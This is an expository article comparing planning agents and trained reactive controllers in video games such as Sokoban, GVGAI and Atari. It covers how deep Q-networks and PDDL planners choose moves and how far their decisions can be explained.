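# Planning agents and trained reactive controllers in video games: performance and explainability

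## The two kinds of agent and the charge that one cannot explain itself

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses a player's moves. Researchers who build such agents for video games mostly use one of two approaches. Some train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to map each screen directly to a button press. Others write a program that predicts the results of several possible moves and picks the most promising one. Either kind can play well, but people who must trust an agent, repair it or learn from it also want to know why it made a particular move. The neural network is regarded as a black box, meaning that its inner workings give people no understandable reason for its output, while the planning program is regarded as leaving a record that someone can check.

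In *Planning from Video Game Descriptions*, Vellido, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2021) worked with General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a collection of more than a hundred small arcade and puzzle games on which researchers compare agents. Other groups had trained networks on these games with some success, but Vellido and colleagues objected that the resulting controllers could not deliberate and relied on black-box models, "making impossible the understanding of the reasoning behind the agent actions".

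That sentence is a remark in the paper's review of related work, and the paper does not test it. The experiments ran five planning programs on ten games and measured how many levels each program solved, how long its plans were and how much time it took. They included no trained network and no human reader. The work cited for the remark does not test it either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) trained three types of network on eight GVGAI games and reported the scores, but did not check whether the networks looked ahead or whether anyone could explain their moves.

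### A position in Sokoban

Sokoban, a puzzle included in GVGAI, is simple enough to show what the terms in this dispute mean. The player moves one cell at a time on a grid and pushes a box one cell by walking into it, unless a wall or another box blocks the way. The player cannot pull boxes. A box disappears when it reaches a hole, and the player wins when no boxes remain. In the level below, `w` marks a wall, `A` the player, `b` the box, `h` the hole and a dot an empty cell.

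```
wwwwww
w.A..w
w.b.hw
w....w
wwwwww
```

The state of a game is everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next; in this level, the cells of the player and the box are enough to describe it. An action is a choice the game allows, here a step left, right, up or down. A reward is a number the game returns after an action, such as one point when the box drops into the hole. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) formalizes play as a loop. At step *i* the player receives an observation *o<sub>i</sub>* of the state *s<sub>i</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>i</sub>*; the game then moves to the state *s<sub>i+1</sub>* and returns a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. In Sokoban the observation shows the whole state, whereas a single frame of a tennis game doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

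A policy is the written or learned rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state, *a* = π(*s*). In this level, the box can stand in 11 cells and the player in any of the 11 cells that the box leaves free, so a complete policy covers at most 121 states. A plan is narrower, defined in *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) as a sequence of actions that leads from one starting state to the goal. In the shortest plan here (left, down, right, right), the player walks round to the left side of the box and pushes it twice.

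A reactive controller applies its policy directly, choosing a move from the current position without working out, at that moment, where the move will lead. A planning, or deliberative, agent predicts and compares consequences before it acts. It needs a forward model, a simulator that returns the next state *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*) for a given state *s* and action *a*. Some games supply the simulator, and in other cases the agent learns one. With four moves available at each step, there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 sequences of four moves, and an agent that runs all of them through the forward model finds exactly one that wins. It can also find out why pushing the box down at once fails. The box lands in the bottom row, and the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it up again.

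A well-trained reactive controller may also step left in this position, so an observer who sees only that step cannot tell which kind of agent made it.

### Looking ahead and being readable

The charge against trained networks combines two questions that have separate answers: whether the agent works out consequences before it moves, and whether a person can read how it arrives at the move. Núñez-Molina and colleagues, two of whom also signed the 2021 paper, make a similar distinction in their review. They sort methods by how they find a solution (reasoning over a model of the game or learning from data) and, separately, by how they represent knowledge (logical formulas or network weights). Their verdict is milder than the earlier remark. They write that methods that reason over a model "tend to be more interpretable" because an analyst can retrace the steps of the reasoning. They add that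 symbolic methods are easier still to interpret because a logical description states the effects of each action explicitly.

How an agent found its policy does not determine whether it plans during play. Before play, a program could use the forward model to compute the best move in each of the Sokoban level's 121 states and store the moves in a table. An agent that looks up its moves in this table is reactive, although planning produced every entry.

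Four familiar designs show how the two questions combine.

| Agent | Looks ahead before a move? | Can a person read how it decides? | What it does in the Sokoban position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written behaviour tree | No | Yes | Follows a written rule, such as "if the hole is to the right of the box, go to the box's left side and push" |
| Deep Q-network | Not by design | No | Computes one number per move from the screen and takes the move with the highest |
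| Classical planner | Yes | Yes | Returns the list left, down, right, right |
| Tree search with learned networks | Yes | Partly | Tries out lines of play and uses a network to judge where they lead |

A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that a game programmer writes by hand. It looks no further ahead than a deep Q-network, yet anyone who knows the notation can follow it. Learned policies can be readable too. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) groups together 54 works whose policies are understandable by their form, including sets of rules, decision trees, equations and short programs. So if the charge holds against a network, the reason must be the form in which the network stores its policy, not its lack of deliberation.

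The entry for the deep Q-network is "not by design" because nobody gives such a network a forward model. Training might still lead it to compute something like a plan in its internal layers, and only measurements inside the network can show whether it does.

A classical planner finds a sequence of actions from a logical description of what each action requires and changes. For one Sokoban turn in which the player pushes a box into a hole, Vellido and colleagues print a plan of five entries: the player's step, the box moving forward, the box vanishing into the hole, and two entries that close the turn. A reader can check each entry against the rules. The plan is easier to read than the search that produced it. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argue in *Explainable Planning* that planners are well placed to explain themselves, but they claim transparency only in the sense that programmers understand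 how the planner makes its decisions.

The same paper uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players by combining tree search with neural networks, as an example of a system whose individual moves nobody can fully understand. AlphaGo looked ahead, and its search tree records which continuations it examined. But it chose between them partly by using a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions, and those evaluations are as opaque as a deep Q-network's.

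### Interpretability and after-the-fact explanation

Someone may be able to explain a policy from outside even when nobody can read it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines interpretability as a passive quality of a model, meaning that a person can understand it from the model itself. It defines explainability as an activity in which an external method, usually applied after training, provides insight into the model's decisions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) draws a similar distinction between transparency, which addresses "how does the model work?", and after-the-fact explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" The vocabulary is unsettled, and Saulières, after reviewing more than 250 papers, found no agreed scheme for classifying them.

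One common way to explain an opaque policy after the fact is to train a second, readable policy to imitate it, such as a small decision tree that copies a network's moves. The copy can be misleading. In the Sokoban level, a tree might learn "stand to the left of the box and push right" and match every move the network makes, while the network is responding to the pattern of walls. The two would choose different moves as soon as the walls changed.

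Interpretability also comes in degrees. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* includes a strict criterion called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can work through its computation. A very deep decision tree fails it, while a network with only a few hidden units may pass. Interpretability depends on the reader too, since an engineer, a player and a legislator will not all understand the same explanation. The word "impossible" in the 2021 remark is therefore strong, because defending it would require ruling out both direct reading and useful after-the-fact explanations for every sort of reader.

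### Three uses of an explanation

Whether an explanation succeeds depends on what a person wants from it. They may want to see the steps of a decision, learn why the agent did not choose another move, or predict what it will do next.

A plan shows its steps, but the reason for a particular step can still be unclear. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep supply within thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network. Someone reading the plan from the top would see an odd action and find its justification only many lines later. Fox and colleagues also warn against explanations that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal" when someone asks why a planner chose an action.

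Someone who asks why an agent made a move often has a different move in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that people's requests for explanation have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. For planners, Fox and colleagues propose carrying out the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the move the person prefers, planning again from there and comparing the results. If someone asks why the Sokoban agent did not first step right, planning again gives a solution of six moves instead of four, because the player has to walk back. If the person prefers the push down, the planner finds no solution, and the level is small enough for it to prove this by checking all the remaining states, of which there are at most 44. In larger problems such proofs are hard, and turning an exhaustive search into an argument that a person can follow is even harder.

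A deep Q-network provides less of an explanation. It computes a score for each move, so one can report that left scored higher than down. Fox and colleagues reject the equivalent explanation for a planner, arguing that a difference in the scores that guide its search explains nothing until someone translates it into terms meaningful to the user.

Prediction is the easiest of the three uses to test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes an experiment called forward simulation, in which people receive an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. For Sokoban, an experimenter would show people a new level and an explanation of the agent, then ask which way it will move. Success on this test does not guarantee success on the other two uses, since a person who has watched an agent for an hour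 may predict it well without knowing how it decides.

### Atari games and GVGAI

Much of the research on these questions uses two collections of games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. By default, the agent receives one 160-by-210-pixel screen at a time and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next. The software can also save the console's exact state and restore it later, so an agent can use the emulator as a forward model: it can try a move, look at the result and go back. The same game can therefore be used to test both a trained network and a planning agent.

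The collection is old but in constant use. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds many of the games to run faster and allow rule changes, calls it the primary benchmark for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. The paper also warns that high scores often depend on shortcuts, cues that earn reward in training but are not what the game is about. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 of the games to test models that process both images and text, and pauses the game while the model computes. This removes the effect of latency, the time between observing the game and delivering an action. In the shooting game Assault, latency can decide whether an agent survives, because an enemy projectile reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears.

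GVGAI began in 2014 as a competition. To stop entrants from tuning agents to one game, its organizers tested every agent on games the entrants had not seen (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *General Video Game AI*). To produce new games with little effort, they used the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which defines a game in two short text files. One lays out a level in characters, like the grid above. The other lists the objects, the character that stands for each, the effect of every kind of collision and the conditions that end the game. The Sokoban file needs one line to make a box vanish when it touches a hole and another to end the game when no boxes remain. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 118 of these games to test language models. It includes Sokoban twice, once with program-generated levels and once with human-designed levels, which tend to need much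 longer plans.

The competition has separate settings for the two kinds of agent. In the planning setting, an agent receives a forward model and has 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it takes slightly longer, the game makes no move for it, and if it takes more than 50 milliseconds, the organizers disqualify it. In the learning setting, the agent has no forward model and must improve by playing. Agents in both settings see the current state of the game but never the VGDL file with its rules. Vellido and colleagues gave their planners more than either setting allows. Their program translates the VGDL file into PDDL, the standard language for describing problems to classical planners, and each planner had up to 15 minutes per level. The readable plans that they contrasted with the black box relied on written rules that the trained networks never had.

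## How a trained network picks a move

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the best-known reactive controller, the deep Q-network, which DeepMind researchers trained to play Atari 2600 games from raw pixels. During play, the network is the agent's whole policy, with no written rules, forward model or search. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) compares algorithms by how they choose positions to examine and how they pass the results back to the current position, and leaves both entries blank for the deep Q-network.

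### From the screen to the button

Before each decision, the program shrinks the Atari screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks it with the previous three frames so that the input shows movement. These 28,224 numbers then pass through a fixed series of layers. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues used the layers below for their GVGAI agents; the last column gives the sizes for Atari frames.

| Layer | Calculation | Numbers passed on |
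|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8×8 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time | 32 maps of 20×20 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4×4, moving 2 at a time | 64 maps of 9×9 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3×3, moving 1 at a time | 64 maps of 7×7 |
| Fully connected | 256 weighted sums of all 3,136 numbers in those maps | 256 |
| Output | One weighted sum of the 256 for each action | 18 |

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position, the first layer multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The filter gives a high number wherever its pattern appears on the screen. The second and third layers do the same to the maps of numbers from the layer before, so their filters respond to arrangements of patterns over larger areas. The fully connected layer combines the third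 layer's results, and the output layer produces one number for each of the 18 joystick actions. The program takes the action with the largest number. At the next decision, it processes new frames and keeps nothing from the last calculation.

### What the numbers stand for

Each output estimates an action value. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by way of the return, the total reward from a moment *t* onwards:

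*R<sub>t</sub>* = *r<sub>t</sub>* + γ*r<sub>t+1</sub>* + γ²*r<sub>t+2</sub>* + …

Here *r<sub>t+k</sub>* is the reward *k* steps after *t*, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The action value *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) is the average return when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy π from then on.

In the Sokoban level above, with one point for the box and γ = 0.99, a perfectly trained network would output 0.970 for left, 0.961 for up, 0.951 for right and 0 for down. Going left wins on the fourth move, so the point is discounted to 0.99³. Stepping up into the wall wastes one move, stepping right wastes two, and pushing the box down makes the level unsolvable.

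Nobody supplies these numbers in training. The agent plays, at first almost at random, and Q-learning corrects its estimates after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The agent took action *a* in state *s*, received the reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*. The "max" term is its current estimate for the best action *a′* in *s′*, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the box drops into the hole, the estimate for that last push rises from 0 to 0.1. When the agent next makes the move before it, that move's estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The effect of the reward spreads backwards from the end of the level in this way, one move at a time. Many agents speed this up by adding several steps of actual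 reward before using an estimate.

A table with an entry for every possible Atari screen would be too large to store, so a network with weights θ approximates it. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between the target, *r* + γ max<sub>*a′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *a′*; θ<sup>−</sup>), and *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ). Here θ<sup>−</sup> is an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment. The program also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because successive frames are too similar to learn from in order.

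Actor-critic training, the main alternative, adjusts the choice itself. The network puts out a probability π(*a* | *s*; θ) for each action, and a second output, the critic, estimates *V*(*s*), the average return from the state under the current policy. After each stretch of play, training moves the weights in the direction

∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*; θ) × (*R<sub>t</sub>* − *V*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)).

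The first factor is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more probable. The second is an estimate of the action's advantage, calculated as the return minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicted 0.95 in the Sokoban position and the agent went left and won with a return of 0.97, the second factor is 0.02 and left becomes slightly more probable. If the agent pushed the box down and got a return of 0, the second factor is −0.95 and that push becomes much less probable. In the agents of Mnih and colleagues, the policy and the critic share all layers before their outputs. Only the policy output is used during play.

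Both methods change the network's weights according to the rewards that followed an action. Neither formula includes a term for whether anyone could explain the action, so training cannot favor a network with understandable reasons for its actions over an equally successful one without them.

### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Some current research agents hardly differ from the design above. Those in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still have three convolutional layers, one hidden layer and a discount of 0.99. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024, conference version 2025), Clark, Towers and colleagues kept the four stacked frames but used a deeper network with 2.9 million weights. They also raised the discount to 0.997, so a future point loses half its value when it is about 231 steps away instead of 69. With few changes, their agent also learned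 to finish Rainbow Road, a notoriously hard track in Mario Kart Wii.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that chooses among joystick actions and learned skills. Each skill is a small policy that takes over the joystick for a while. The main network estimates the value of every action and every skill and picks the one with the highest value. A second network discovers slowly changing features of the game, and one skill learns to increase such a feature while another learns to decrease it. An observer can see which skill is running, but *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) points out that designs of this sort do not expose the process that selected the skill.

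In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to imitate people, without any reward, using 40,000 hours of gameplay video in which the player's button presses appear on screen. The model takes in one frame and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions without predicting what any of them will lead to. Its developers call it a "fast-reacting system-1 sensory model" that cannot plan over long horizons. Other agents plan explicitly. *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment built on Grand Theft Auto, lists one of these, Cradle, which plays commercial games with separate modules for planning and memory, alongside Lumine, a single trained model that goes from image to keyboard and mouse.

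### Two futures with one value

If a deep Q-network with a discount of 0.99 outputs 0.904 for "fire", the agent could, for example, be expecting either a certain point ten steps from now (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904) or a 50% chance of two points at that step (½ × 2 × 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904). Nobody can tell from the output alone which of these futures the agent has learned to expect.

The problem is milder in the Sokoban level, where there is only one point to win. Someone who knows this can infer from the value of 0.970 that the win comes on the fourth move, but not which route leads to it. This inference fails when a game has rewards of different sizes or involves chance. Some Atari agents also train only on the sign of each reward, so two points count as one and the gamble above would be worth 0.452. Lintunen and Machado instead compress large rewards, so two points still count for more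 than one.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's learned values don't always reveal which path it expects to follow. In their example, an agent chooses between two paths, and at the end of each it can collect either two points or one. Both first moves have the value 2, as does the starting state, so nobody can infer the expected path from these values. The proof depends on a tie between two best paths and covers only what can be inferred from the values. Someone with a forward model could simulate the trained agent and see where it goes. Yau and colleagues answer that this shows how the agent will behave, which can differ from what it learned to expect, for instance when the game has changed since training.

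Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each action value, the program keeps a "belief map", which estimates how often the agent will visit each state afterwards, with later visits discounted like rewards. In the example above, the safe future has an entry of 0.904 at the state that pays one point, and the gamble has 0.452 at the state that pays two. Multiplying each entry by its reward gives 0.904 in both cases, but the maps differ. In blackjack, such a map showed that a badly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it had learned to overestimate its chance of going over 21. For games small enough to fit in a table, the maps provably agree with the action values if both start at zero. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and the three test problems were far simpler than an Atari game.

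The networks of Clark and colleagues and of Lintunen and Machado estimate the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, not just the average. For the certain point, every outcome in the distribution would be 0.904; for the gamble, half would be 0 and half 1.809. A reader could then tell the safe choice from the risky one. The distribution still does not show where the points come from, since sinking a submarine and rescuing a diver look alike if they earn the same number of points. Wayfarer also averages the distribution before it compares actions, so the spread does not affect its choice.

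### What anyone can read in the network

The action values rank the options, and the distance between the top two, the action gap, shows how close the choice was. Clark and colleagues measured it in the shooting game Phoenix. Their agent's average gap was 0.28, and its preferred action changed between one step and the next 37 percent of the time. Without one component of the training rule, the average gap shrank to 0.055 and the preferred action changed 48 percent of the time. When the gap is small, a slight error in the estimates could flip the choice, but the gap is a poor measure of how good the reason for the choice is. In the Sokoban position, the gap between left and the pointless step up is only about 0.01, because a wasted move lowers the value so little.

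A researcher can also record the activity of every layer, colour the pixels that most affect an output, switch off parts of the network, or read its weights from a file. With 18 actions, the network in the table above has about 886,000 weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we can list all of a network's weights and elementary operations, but beyond that "we cannot say" how it chooses one Go move over another.

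One decision takes about 8.5 million multiplications, so a person doing one per second without a break would need 99 days to retrace it. The network is therefore far from simulatable. It also fails a second criterion in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, decomposability, which requires that a person can intuitively understand each input, parameter and calculation. A single weight in the second layer, for example, has no meaning that a player would recognise.

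Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for judging a Go position, so a network that plays Go well may be hard to understand partly because Go is complicated. Most Atari games are presumably closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go, so the argument is weaker for them.

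Complete access to a system's internals can yield little understanding of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of a chip of the same family as the Atari console's processor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game, but the transistors involved perform simple operations that the game happened to need, such as addition, and are not specific to it. None of the methods recovered the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn.

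### A missing reason and missing reasoning

Engineers designed the chip with an intelligible organisation, but the methods failed to find it. A trained network may likewise compute something like a plan that nobody has yet identified, so failing to find its reasons does not show that it has none.

A Sokoban network that gives good values in levels it never met in training must produce numbers that depend on whether the box can still reach the hole after each move. It might do this by searching through possible moves internally, even though no programmer wrote that search. Or it might respond to patterns associated with failure in training, such as a box on the bottom row with the hole above it. Either kind of network could output 0.970 for left and 0 for down. Yau and colleagues state that their proof does not address internal computation.

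The design limits any such hidden plan, because a network that passes each input once through five layers has few stages of calculation in which to look ahead. It also has little need to look ahead, because the value it learned for each move already reflects the move's consequences. Lintunen and Machado note that one can regard the store of past steps as a model of the game, and training on it as planning. That planning takes place before the move, as it does for an agent that looks up its moves in a precomputed table.

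The design of a deep Q-network means that its output contains no reason for a move, but it doesn't settle whether the network reasons internally. Even if researchers found a plan inside a network, a player would have no explanation until someone translated the plan into moves and objects.

### What reactive control buys

The network performs the same 8.5 million multiplications for every screen, whether it shows one enemy or thirty. A processor that performs a billion multiplications per second finishes them in under 9 milliseconds, well within the 40 milliseconds GVGAI allows. The agent also needs no forward model while it plays, which matters outside research collections because few commercial games supply one.

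Recent work with language models shows how much decision time can affect performance. *AutoPILOT* (2026) compares two programs that connect such a model to browser games. In VISTA, each call to the model produces at most one action. VISTA succeeded in 84.1 percent of tasks when the game waited for the model and 42.9 percent when the game kept running. The other program lets the model write a small reactive controller, which responds to the screen on its own until it hands back control. This program succeeded in 80.0 percent of tasks in real time. The comparison includes no deep Q-network, so it shows the effect of slow decisions but not how well a trained network would have played.

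A fixed decision time can still be long. NitroGen refines each batch of actions in 16 rounds, and Magne and colleagues froze the game while it did so, leaving real-time play to future work.

Reactive agents choose moves quickly but take a long time to train. Clark and colleagues designed their agent to need little computing power, but it still plays 200 million frames of a game in training, which takes just under 12 hours on a powerful desktop computer. It has to start afresh for each new game.

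## How a planning agent picks a move

Many planning agents need no training on a game, but they take longer than trained reactive controllers to make each decision, and they all need a forward model. That model can be a written description of the rules, a simulator that returns the next state, or a neural network trained to predict what follows an action. How much a person can read about a decision afterwards depends largely on which kind of model the agent used.

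### From a game file to a plan

A classical planner works from written rules. In PDDL, each action has parameters (the objects involved), preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts that it changes). For example, an action that makes a boulder fall one cell has the boulder, its column, its row and the row below as parameters. Its preconditions are that the boulder is in the cell at that column and row, and that the cell below is not a wall. Its effects delete the fact that the boulder is in the old cell and add the fact that it is in the new one.

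Writing such a description by hand for a whole game takes an expert a long time, so Vellido and colleagues automated it. They wrote reusable PDDL templates for the kinds of objects, players and collisions that VGDL offers. Their program reads a game's VGDL file, selects the matching templates and fills in the names. It generates 12 actions for Sokoban and 26 for ChipsChallenge, a puzzle with many more kinds of object. The early version of PDDL they used has no numbers, so the program represents coordinates as objects with names such as n0, n1 and n2, and adds facts that give their order.

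The program also derives the goal, which in Sokoban is that every box is "dead". If the player has to survive for 50 turns, the program adds a turn counter. It takes the starting facts from the level's grid. In the Sokoban level above, the box becomes `(at n2 n2 box_2_2)`.

A planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. GVGAI processes every turn in a fixed order, which PDDL cannot express directly, so the program adds bookkeeping actions that enforce that order. This is why the Sokoban turn mentioned earlier, in which a box falls into a hole, has five entries.

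| Entry in the plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| `AVATAR_ACTION_MOVE_DOWN (avatar n3 n4 n5)` | In column 3, the player steps from row 4 into row 5, where the box is |
| `BOX_AVATAR_BOUNCEFORWARD_DOWN (box_3_4 avatar n3 n5 n6)` | Player and box share a cell, so the box moves on to row 6 |
| `BOX_HOLE_KILLSPRITE (box_3_4 hole_3_6 n3 n6)` | Box and hole share a cell, so the box disappears |
| `END-TURN-INTERACTIONS ()` | No collisions remain to be resolved |
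| `END-TURN-SPRITES ()` | Every object that moves by itself has moved, and the turn ends |

The agent chooses only the step down. The rules determine the next two entries, and the last two are bookkeeping. By the same pattern, the four-move solution of the earlier level would take 15 entries. A reader also has to know that `box_3_4` is named for where the box stood when planning began. By this turn, the player has already pushed it from row 4 to row 5.

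Readers who know the notation can trace why each entry is there. The player's step puts the player and the box in the same cell, which is a precondition of the push. The push puts the box in the hole's cell, which is a precondition of the box's disappearance, the goal.

### When the game departs from the plan

The PDDL description is deterministic, but some of the games involve chance. Before the agent sends a move, it checks that the move's preconditions still hold. If one fails, the agent discards the plan, writes a new problem file from the current state and calls the planner again.

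This check covers only the next move. Fox and colleagues describe one that covers the whole plan, for an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour. At time 215 in its plan, the vehicle detected that two waypoints further along the route were not connected. The plan relied on that connection at time 401. The monitoring software compares each new observation with the preconditions of every action in the plan, so it called for a new plan immediately and could report which condition had changed. An agent that checks only its next move would not have detected the problem until it reached the gap.

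A plan is also guaranteed to win only if the PDDL description matches the game. Vellido and colleagues could not prove that it does, because VGDL has no formal definition to compare it with, so they tested each template on the smallest problem that would exercise it and watched the agent play. They also treated walls and other static objects as facts about cells, a simplification they concede is not faithful to VGDL. When a plan fails in the game, a reader can search the description for the mistake, but the plan itself contains no sign of it.

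### Five planners on a hundred levels

The five planners in the test by Vellido and colleagues each attempted 100 levels, ten from each game, within the 15-minute limit.

| Planner | Method | Levels solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DUAL-BFWS | Best-first search that favours new situations | 99 |
| Saarplan | Search that splits the facts into groups | 41 |
| Fast Downward (A*) | Search guided by estimated distance to the goal | 41 |
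| Fast Downward (LAMA) | Search guided by several such estimates | 38 |
| Madagascar | Translation into a logic puzzle for a general solver | 32 |

A level counts as solved if the planner found a plan for the deterministic description. In four of the games (Boulderdash, Butterflies, CakyBaky and Zelda), random events can make a plan fail, so the agent may not win every level counted as solved.

Vellido and colleagues attribute most of the failures to grounding. A PDDL action is general, so one action can describe pushing any box down in any column. Many planners first ground each action, replacing it with all the specific versions that a level allows, because they can search specific facts and actions faster. The push takes a box, the player, a column and two rows as parameters. In a level with 10 boxes and coordinates from 0 to 19, there are 10 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 80,000 ways to fill them in.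 The planner can throw out those in which the second row does not come directly after the first, which leaves 3,800. The number of versions grows faster for collisions between moving objects, because any two can meet in any cell. With 50 objects of one kind and 50 of another on 400 cells, one collision rule has a million versions. The planner can run out of time or memory before it considers any moves.

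The published tables give only total times, so they do not show how much of each failure was due to grounding, but the results fit that explanation. Only DUAL-BFWS solved any level of Boulderdash, its simplified version or ChipsChallenge, all of which have many objects or rules. Vellido and colleagues think it avoided these failures because it begins with a quick search that finds a provisional plan early. Its plans tended to be longer than those of the other planners that completed grounding. In Zelda, Fast Downward with A* found shorter plans overall and took 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 1.48 seconds for DUAL-BFWS.

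DUAL-BFWS's mean planning time per level ranged from 0.22 seconds in Zenpuzzle to 119 seconds in Bait, with Sokoban at 79 seconds. Even the shortest of these times is more than five times the 40 milliseconds GVGAI allows for a move. One plan can cover a whole level, so the agent might plan only once, but in a game with chance it has to plan again whenever a precondition fails.

### Why not another move?

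Fox and colleagues proposed inserting the person's preferred move and planning again to produce a second plan. Their paper and later papers that build on it describe ways to use this plan.

One difficulty is that the planner may undo the suggested move. In the six-move Sokoban plan that begins with a step right, the player steps back left and carries on with the original plan. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) compares two plans by listing the actions kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost. Here the list would show four actions kept, none removed, two added and a difference of two moves, which gives little information about the merits of going right. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding a return to the state where the person intervened. The player must then go down the right side of the box, along the bottom row and up to the box's left side, and the solution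 takes eight moves. In larger problems, the planner may still find a longer detour back to the original plan, in which case the answer is the cost of each plan.

A comparison can show that an alternative is worse without showing why. Fox and colleagues describe a plan for two rovers that must sample rock and soil, take a photograph and transmit the data. The plan lasts 53 time units, and Rover 0 only collects and transmits the rock sample. If someone asks why Rover 1 doesn't take that sample, the planner removes the option of using Rover 0 for it and finds a plan of 63 units in which Rover 1 does everything. If the person then insists that Rover 0 do something, the planner sends it on a pointless drive. If Rover 0 must achieve a goal other than sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan. This is because Rover 0 cannot reach the soil, and only Rover 1 carries a camera that works for the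 photograph. The planner's answers narrow the question down, but a person has to find these reasons in the problem description.

Comparing a plan with an alternative sometimes shows the reason for a move. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver pallets. After Tom prepares the last shelf, the plan sends it to a neighbouring one for no obvious purpose. When the planner has to leave out this drive, the new plan takes 23.5 time units instead of 20.0, because Tom is standing where Jerry needs to unload.

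To find out what people want to know about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions and about 90 percent contrasted something in the plan with an alternative. Participants most often asked why the plan included some action at all (75 questions), and next most often why it used one action at a certain point instead of another (35). The researchers' program translates each type of question into a change to the PDDL model. To force an action into the plan, it adds a new fact that only this action can make true and adds that fact to the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that the goal requires and the action deletes. The original planner solves the altered problem, a separate program checks the result against the original model, and the person sees the two plans side by side with the differences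 marked in colour.

To answer each question, the planner must run again on an altered problem. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems. For each problem, the median extra time to a first plan was under 4 seconds, but the planner failed to solve 86 of the altered problems within the time limit, which was 3 minutes for most of them. Forbidding an action was the hardest change, with 30 failures in 120 attempts, although it answers the question people had asked most often.

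Some of the random alternatives produced better plans than the original. In one crate-stacking problem, replacing an action shortened a 256-unit plan by 85 units. The planner had failed to find the better plan rather than rejecting it for a reason. This affects what counts as an explanation of the planner's choice. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that a choice is justified if it proves no worse than the one the person would have made. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls for an explanation that lets the person verify either that the planner's method cannot produce the alternative or that the alternative is no better. If the planner runs out of time on the altered problem, it has not shown either of these things.

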